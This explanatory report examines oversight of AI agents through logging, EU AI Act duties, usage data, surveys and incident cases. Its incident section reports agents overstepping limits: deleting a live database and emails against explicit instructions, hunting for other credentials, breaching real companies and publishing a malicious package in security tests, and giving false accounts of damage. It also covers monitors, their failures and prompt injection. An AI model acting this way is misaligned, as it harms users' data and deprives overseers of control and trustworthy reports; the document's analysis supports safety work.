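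### How long to keep logs, and the cost to privacy

The parts of a log that best explain an action are often the most sensitive. A customer may mention an illness in a refund request, and a programmer may paste a password into a prompt. Logging copies that text into another system, where more employees may be able to read it and an attacker may find it.

Codex has a separate setting for logging users' prompts, and OpenAI's published configuration turns it on. Turning it off would protect employees' privacy, but it would also keep the user's request out of the log, and that request is often the best evidence of whether the agent overreached.

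One way to reduce this conflict is to give the agent less sensitive data. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that contributed a case study to IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. The agent works with reference codes for employees and never receives their salaries or bank details. A protected part of the computer does the calculations. The company also says it records every step, including blocked actions, in a tamper-proof log. These claims are the company's own, and the case study includes no independent test of them.

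The shop could also delete the text earlier than the rest of the entry. For example, it could keep customers' messages for six months, but keep amounts, permissions and results for several years in case of a dispute. Deleting part of an entry would normally break a hash chain, so the shop can store each message separately and put only its hash in the chain. The hash should cover both the message and a random number stored with it, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash. The shop can later delete the message and the number without affecting the chain.

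How long to keep the full entry depends on how long problems take to appear. If customers often complain about a refund two months later, a log kept for 30 days will be gone when the shop needs it.

### Recording, reading and acting

A log prevents harm only if someone reads and acts on it. Suppose the refund agent starts paying bad claims at 9 pm. The log records each payment within seconds, and an alert about the unusual total goes out at 10 pm. If only the payments manager can suspend the agent, and the manager is asleep until 7 am, the payments continue all night unless the daily cap stops them.

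IMDA acknowledges that agents produce too many log entries for people to read and recommends several kinds of automatic alert. Some have fixed triggers, such as an attempt at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. Others use statistical methods to find unusual behaviour, or use agents to monitor other agents. The company should decide in advance what each alert leads to. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might pause the agent until a person investigates. IMDA recommends denying the action by default if the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor is reachable.

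Dayos, a business software company in another of IMDA's case studies, mostly reviews its logs on a schedule. Its agent handles about 60% of internal IT tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a cross-section of these tickets, including the agent's reasoning and confidence. Dayos accepts the delay because it considers all of these actions reversible. That seems too optimistic for access requests, because someone wrongly given access to a file can copy it before the next review.

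A company can also use logs to check its human reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections or very fast responses may mean that they approve actions without checking them. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Planting known errors and recording whether reviewers catch them would help to show which explanation is right.

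*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), by the evaluation group METR, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its most capable models.

### What the EU AI Act requires

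The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These are AI in products covered by EU safety law and systems for sensitive uses. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of sensitive uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the refund agent probably wouldn't be, even though it moves money without a person's approval.

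These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers, they now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

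The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use is therefore both.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Providers, through the system's design | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
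| 14, human oversight | Mainly providers, through the system's design | People must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop the system |
| 19, stored logs | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26, use of the system | Deployers | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious problems, and keep the logs they control for at least six months |

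Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to include events that help identify risks or major changes, and that help the provider and deployer monitor the system. It doesn't specifically mention prompts, tool arguments or approvals. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, for which logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

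*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough to comply when people and AI work together, because they don't capture the unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight behind many serious failures. This is a good reason to record who approved an action and what they saw. It is less clear that the law requires these records, because Article 12 explicitly requires reviewers' identities only for biometric identification. The European Commission has to issue guidelines covering Article 12, which may settle the question.

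Article 14, as published by the law firm activeMind.legal, also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this requirement would be hard to enforce, and that a duty aimed at providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the conditions of its use cause the bias. The experiments on reviewers support this concern, since programmers missed most silent faults despite a warning about their tests.

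The European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of deployers' duties, adds that deployers must notify workers and their representatives when they use a high-risk system in the workplace, and must inform people subject to decisions made with its help. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state what they can decide, when they must intervene and whom they contact if something goes wrong. Companies also often lack proof that their retention policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

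Deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. If a supplier hosts the agent, most of the logs may be on the supplier's computers. IMDA advises companies to ask suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls and access history, and to restrict the agent's access or choose another product if these are missing.

Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can also override the six-month minimum. The amended Act confirms that EU data protection law still applies to information that companies process to comply with the Act. Data protection law would apply to the refund agent's logs if the shop served customers in the EU, even if the agent wasn't high-risk.

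If a system is on the market before the relevant new date, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will generally apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It isn't clear how the test for significant changes will apply to agents, whose owners often replace the model or add tools. Letting a hiring agent reject applicants on its own would probably count as a significant change, but a routine model update might not.

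### Official guidance for agents

IMDA's framework is guidance, not law, but it includes detailed recommendations and examples. One example comes from GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services. In October 2025, GovTech gave programming agents only to its own employees, who could use them on lower-risk systems but could not connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. During this first phase, it began setting up central logging and monitoring, before extending the agents to other government agencies.

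American guidance was at an earlier stage in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, consists mostly of questions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how companies can make agents' logs tamper-proof, how the logs can show an agent's intent as well as its actions, and how to link each action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. NIST collected comments until 2 April.

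The proposed project would build a working example from commercial products and publish a guide to it. The example would link actions to the agent that took them and track where prompts and data came from, which could help investigators find the source of a prompt injection. Booth and colleagues would at first cover only agents used within companies, which are easier to control and observe. A shop that receives refund requests from its customers' own AI agents would still need another way to identify those agents.

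## What usage data, interviews and surveys show

A company that runs agents for many customers can use its logs to study how people oversee agents in ordinary work. Researchers have also interviewed programmers, and security companies have surveyed managers. All three sources suggest that people approve fewer actions individually as they get used to agents. There is much less evidence on whether their remaining checks catch mistakes.

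### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers two sets of data. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it could study only individual tool calls in software that other companies build on its models.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions run without approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic counted a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

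Anthropic suggests that experienced users interrupt Claude more often because they let it work and step in when something goes wrong, whereas new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt. This is plausible, but the extra interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although the list is incomplete and Claude itself classified the interruptions. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more corrections.

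The figures may also exaggerate how much people change. They cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people discovering the automatic approval setting.

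The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns left little time for supervision. The longest 0.1% of turns lengthened from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35% of these stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Stopping to ask helps when the model is unsure, but an agent that wrongly assumes it has permission has no reason to ask.

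### What Anthropic could see of other companies' agents

Anthropic's second dataset was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude classified each call using its context, including the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

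Involvement is a much weaker standard than approval. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified an interaction as having no human involvement, but it sometimes classified a person as involved when nobody was. For example, the context might contain a user's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, customers may review an agent's work in their own software, which Anthropic can't observe, so the true share could be higher or lower.

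People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps.

The share of irreversible actions differs widely between agents, though it averages only 0.8%. At that rate, a person could approve all 80 irreversible actions in every 10,000 calls in under three hours, at two minutes each. Nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, and agents that make many small file edits count more heavily in the average than agents that finish a job in a few steps. A refund agent that reads the ticket, reads the order, pays and replies sends an email, which can't be undone, in one of every four calls.

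Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the actions were real. Many of the riskiest looked like security tests, and it couldn't determine whether an agent's financial trades went through. It couldn't reliably link separate calls into a session either, so this method can't detect harm from a series of individually acceptable steps.

Anthropic argues from these results that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The usage data show that people move away from approving each action, but the study didn't measure whether more harm followed, so the data support only part of this argument. The experiments on approval fatigue support Anthropic's position better.

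### Approvals, plans and standing permissions

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. If 10 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, an attentive user who rejects only those approves 99.9%, and a user who reads nothing approves 100%. Claude Code's users rejected about 300 in 10,000, far more than the 10 a perfect reviewer would need to reject in this example. Many of those rejections were presumably because users disagreed with the approach, not because they saw danger. The approval rate for dangerous requests is a better measure of attention, and it was over 86% in Anthropic's experiment with testers.

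The comparison with plans is also less striking than it looks, because a plan covers many steps. A user with an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step would reject 39% of 16-step plans without paying any closer attention. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for changes before work begins, whereas denying a command interrupts a job under way.

Permission settings are better evidence, because they record when users have chosen to stop being asked for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. Allowing every Python command is nearly as broad as allowing everything, since Python code can delete files or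 send data to a stranger. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so the proportion with almost unlimited permissions could be 48% or about 24%.

Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At an assumed 10 prompts an hour, they would make 200 decisions a week, which would help explain why people write such rules.

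A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts. These sessions barely count toward the 97% figure, so it leaves out much of the least supervised work. Bypassing prompts can be reasonable on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of these sessions ran on one. It also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure is harder to interpret because "don't ask again" might cover only one harmless command.

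All these settings date from before auto mode became the default. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared actual harm under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

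Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing harm across all sessions also requires knowing how often the safety system flags sessions in each mode. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the system flags 1,000 in each, it finds 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 24 in auto mode. If it flags 3,000 in auto mode instead, it finds 72 there, more than under manual approval. The two modes come out equal if the system flags auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions compared. The system might flag auto mode sessions more often if, for instance,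 a blocked command triggers a flag. It might also flag them less often, in which case auto mode's advantage is larger than the percentages suggest.

The two groups also contained different people doing different work. Users had to turn on auto mode themselves in those months, and those who did may have had safer projects or better habits. If the manual group included people with broad allow rules, some of the harmful commands may have run without a prompt, which would be a failure of the rule rather than of a person's judgment about the command. Other differences could make auto mode look worse. If people used it for longer jobs, each session gave the agent more chances to do damage.

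The grader is also a model, and if it judges harm much as auto mode's classifier does, it will tend to overlook the same mistakes, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The grader also had to decide what the user had explicitly requested, and misjudging consent was the classifier's most common error in Anthropic's March tests. Anthropic doesn't report how often the grades matched those of human reviewers.

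The direction of the result is believable because auto mode also caught far more dangerous commands than people did in the controlled experiment. But the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 is a poor estimate of how much harm auto mode prevents. Randomly assigning users to one mode or the other would give a much better estimate.

### How developers describe their own oversight

Logs can't record what people were thinking when they approved an action or let an agent run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. All 17 developers used agents at least weekly in their jobs, and 12 used them daily.

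The developers described four forms of oversight:

| Form | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Wrote instructions for the project, listed forbidden actions, adjusted settings | They felt they had little control over what the agent then did |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the job into small pieces, sometimes wrote the key code themselves | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
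| Live monitoring | Glanced at the agent's actions or reasoning, stopped it if necessary | The agent's explanations could be wrong, and redirecting it often failed |
| Later review | Read the changes, ran tests, asked another model to check | They had to understand code they hadn't written, and review it again after each fix |

The developers put a lot of effort into planning, partly so they would have less to review later. This makes it more plausible that Claude Code users think harder about plans than about individual commands. The developers differed much more in how they set limits beforehand. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. A third couldn't choose the settings because a different team had installed the agent.

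The developers rarely monitored agents live, and most never deliberately followed the agent's reasoning. Some noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare partly because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and the developer could check the result.

The developers discussed reviewing an agent's work afterward more than any other form of oversight. How strictly they reviewed it depended on the task. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

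Even so, they relied on shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

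Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary when there is more work than anyone can fully check. That seems fair, but in the experiments on finished work, passing tests and a reasonable-looking process often hid mistakes. One developer was also more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but agreement is a useful check only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

Interviews with 17 people can show kinds of behaviour but not how common they are. The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and the researchers acknowledge that this shaped the four categories. They recruited participants through professional contacts, mostly at companies with generous AI budgets. The interviews are more than a year old, and people now give agents longer jobs, for which quick glances and a final review may not be enough.

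### Surveys of organisations

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes the figures to a report by Illumio, based on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems on a company's network can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

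An organisation could count towards the 70% figure by letting AI make one kind of low-risk decision, such as resetting a password, while a person still approves everything else. The figure therefore doesn't show that 70% of organisations have stopped approving agents' actions, or what share of actions now run without approval.

When asked whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, 84% of respondents said they did. Only 49% answered yes to the audit question, which covered every action. The gap suggests that many managers are confident about monitoring that they know is incomplete.

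Illumio also found that 76% of organisations had experienced an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. That figure includes cases where the AI only made a bad recommendation, which 35% reported. About a quarter (24%) said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action, and the same share said it had accessed data it shouldn't have.

In the same survey, 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls, which Zorz finds odd. The question may explain some of the gap, since a company with a good list of permitted actions might still name two other controls. But 62% also agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

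Other surveys gave quite different numbers. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* covers research by Salt Security, another security company. Cequence, which sells protection for software and AI agents, ran a survey with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, asked about human verification. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site.

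| Survey | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Illumio | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Salt Security | 12.5% fully track agents' actions, and 17.5% can interrupt agents automatically |
| Cequence | 94% trust that their agents don't have more access than they need, but 33% enforce it |
| Dynatrace | A person verifies 69% of agents' decisions |
| VentureBeat, August | 56% let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or plan to within a year |

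Illumio's 49% and Salt Security's 12.5% are supposed to measure nearly the same ability. The difference probably comes from the wording and the choice of respondents, so either number is a poor estimate for companies in general.

VentureBeat's figure had been 75% in July. The fall and Illumio's finding that companies are delegating more can both be true. VentureBeat asked only organisations that already deploy autonomous agents, and its figure combines current practice with plans. Companies could drop some of those plans and still delegate more than they did a year ago. A fall of 19 points in about a month may also be due more to who answered than to any change in policy.

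### Comparing the three kinds of source

Usage data, interviews and surveys are all consistent with a move away from approving each action as it happens. Claude Code users write broad rules or turn off approval prompts. The interviewed developers set limits and agree on plans beforehand, then review the result. Managers report letting AI make decisions that people used to approve. The agreement between such different methods is somewhat reassuring, although most of the people studied work in software, IT or security.

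The sources agree less on live monitoring. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively watching, but the developers in the interviews rarely watched at all. Both findings would fit a user who does something else and returns when a job takes too long, since slowness was one of the main reasons people interrupted Claude.

Anthropic used a model to estimate that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. Dynatrace's respondents reported that a person verified 69% of decisions. The similarity between these figures is probably a coincidence. Neither shows that anyone examined an action carefully enough to catch a mistake.

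Self-reports are especially weak on that point, because people who miss a fault usually don't know they missed it. Managers also have to report on what their staff do, which they may not know. A security manager could honestly report that a person approves every command, even if programmers in the same company start a quarter of their sessions in bypass mode.

Usage logs avoid this problem but cover only one company's customers and depend on how its product works. If Claude Code had asked for approval less often by default, fewer people would have needed to bypass its prompts. OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions and Cursor's interruption rates come from other companies, but they measure automated reviewers, not people's attention. These sources provide little evidence about clerks who oversee refunds or payments, where nobody can quickly test whether the agent was right.

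A company can get better evidence from its own logs than from survey answers. It could pick a day from last month, try to list everything one agent did and who or what permitted each action, then compare the list with the records of the systems the agent used. It could also count the sessions that ran with approvals turned off. The results would apply only to that company, but they wouldn't depend on how confident its managers are.

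## Incident reports: what failed when agents did damage

Incident reports describe cases where supervision of agents failed, sometimes in enough detail to identify the missing control. The largest collection of these reports covers programming agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files.

### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. It excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

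Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels. A single report could be labelled with several causes.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 168 | |
| Wrong action | 130 | The agent deleted files the user wanted to archive |
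| Instruction ignored or lost | 56 | The agent acknowledged a rule, then skipped it |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led the agent to leak passwords |
| **Harness** | 218 | |
| Protection that failed | 147 | The harness blocked its own delete tool, but the agent used a shell command instead |
| Fixed permissions that didn't suit the task | 130 | A user turned off delete protection for one clean-up, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
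| **User's review** | 105 | |
| Automatic approval | 80 | The user had turned off prompts |
| Uninformative prompts | 31 | The prompt named a script but didn't show what it would do |

User review played a part in just over a third of the reports. The researchers have no category for someone who gets a clear prompt and approves it anyway, although the experiments on approval suggest this is common. People who did that may also be less willing to post about it.

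The harness was a cause in three quarters of the reports. The share is probably lower for ordinary accidents, because reports of attacks and weaknesses tend to focus on flaws in the software's protections. It is also easy to think of a safeguard that would have prevented an accident after it has happened. The researchers were proposing their own safeguard, so they had some interest in this conclusion.

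Agents could not be relied on to report the damage they had done. In 68% of cases where the report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. Among cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

The proposed safeguard, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes separate until the user accepts them. It also asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same as without YoloFS, and needed fewer responses from the user. These are small tests by the system's developers, but holding changes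 back would have helped in several of the cases below.

### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr, Lemkin's own community for people who run software businesses, published an account of the incident.

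The agent could reach the live data because Replit used a single database for both development and the published app, which SaaStr hadn't realised. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it 11 times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and SaaStr found no way to enforce it on Replit. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data.

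The public evidence is mainly Lemkin's screenshots of the chat. According to SFist (2025), the agent wrote in them that it had "panicked" and had disregarded an instruction to show all changes before making them. This admission confirms that the instruction existed, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards. The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, but SaaStr recovered the data.

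Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and within days the company announced separate databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the databases are separate and the agent's sessions connect to the development one. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, though SaaStr doubted that this was a real freeze.

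### The inbox of a safety researcher

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent ran on her Mac mini and could delete messages as well as read them. It deleted more than 200. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

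Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but the main inbox was larger. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the deletion to compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation to make room for more. The condensed version left out the instruction to wait. The same thing happened in 28 of the 290 file reports. The trial couldn't have revealed the problem if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

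The agent later acknowledged in the chat that it had broken the instruction, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. The extent of the loss is less certain, because Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored them unless the agent deleted them permanently. It isn't clear whether she restored them.

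### Mistakes and near misses inside Anthropic

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes, a vague request to clean up old branches led an agent to delete branches on a shared server. Another agent in the log uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a live database. A fourth met a login error and, instead of asking for permission, began searching for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task.

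These agents could evidently reach shared code, engineers' credentials and live systems. Anthropic doesn't report which approvals they needed or whether it reversed the damage. A team can usually restore a deleted branch if someone still has a copy. It can also replace an exposed token, but it can't always be sure that nobody used the token first.

Anthropic concluded from its records that the agents in the first three cases were trying to help and went further than the user intended. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake about what an action would affect, such as believing a shared system is a private test system. Better information about the system might correct that kind of mistake, but it wouldn't stop an agent that knowingly uses someone else's token.

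Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode's reviewer blocked inside the company. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, it tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

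The reviewer was switched on and worked in these three cases, but Anthropic chose them and does not list any harmful actions that the reviewer allowed. The agent that tried to shut down 2,000 pods apparently had enough access to do so, which left the reviewer as the last barrier. The reviewer missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers, so narrower access would have been a useful additional safeguard.

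### Security tests that reached real companies

Agents can also have access that nobody meant to give them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September.

In each test, the model had to find secret information hidden on a fictional target's computer. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The instructions didn't define which systems were off limits, and no person had to approve the model's actions during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, to measure what the models could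 do.

Claude Opus 4.7 copied user data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted some records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then reached a security company's data. An internal research model entered another company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

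Anthropic had full transcripts of these runs, but nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. It found the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, on 24 July. The two affected organisations that it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

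Anthropic first concluded, in July, that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation, largely because they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. By September it had tested that explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its beliefs.

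When Anthropic tested an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning in the transcripts, the monitor made a similar mistake, concluding from Mythos 5's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Auto mode's reviewer, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

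The damage was only partly reversible. PyPI removed the package automatically, and the organisations could replace their passwords, but they couldn't take back copied data.

Network isolation can fail too. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

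### A law professor's lecture notes

On 4 November 2026, Claude was renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, when it deleted the autumn syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach.

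Claude evidently had permission to delete the original files, although the job only required changing page numbers. It isn't clear which approval setting was in use. Anthropic had planned to make auto mode the default in most Claude apps, starting about a week before the incident, so an automated reviewer may have checked the deletion. In a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent blamed the loss on "my own carelessness". Like the messages from Replit's agent, this doesn't explain what went wrong.

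Having Claude edit a copy is safer if the copy is really separate from the original. In September, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. Cross attributes this to a Windows folder link that led Claude to misread where the copy ended. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the deletion as an allegation. If the account is right, a sandbox that checked the files' real location would probably have blocked the deletion.

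### Which control would have stopped each case

| Case | Control | State at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's database | A live database that the agent couldn't change | Absent |
| Yue's inbox | Read-only access, or a delete tool that waits for approval | Absent, with only a written instruction in its place |
| Anthropic's branches | A credential that couldn't delete shared branches | Apparently absent |
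| Security tests | A network with no connection to the internet | Ineffective, because the connection was open |
| Security tests | The safeguards on released models | Switched off for the tests |
| Baude's notes | A separate working copy | Apparently absent |

Lemkin and Yue had both required approval, but only in text given to the model. Yan uses the inbox case to argue that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily enforced, and that a person may intervene too late. An approval prompt from the software would have been a firmer limit, but approving 200 emails one at a time would soon have become tiring. A single request listing all the messages would have given Yue a better chance to notice the problem.

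Yue's agent could have made its suggestions with read-only access. But it is unreasonable to expect every user to see the need for such limits. Lemkin didn't know the two databases were the same, and Yue had seen weeks of good results. Companies that design these products are better placed to set safe defaults, as Replit eventually did.

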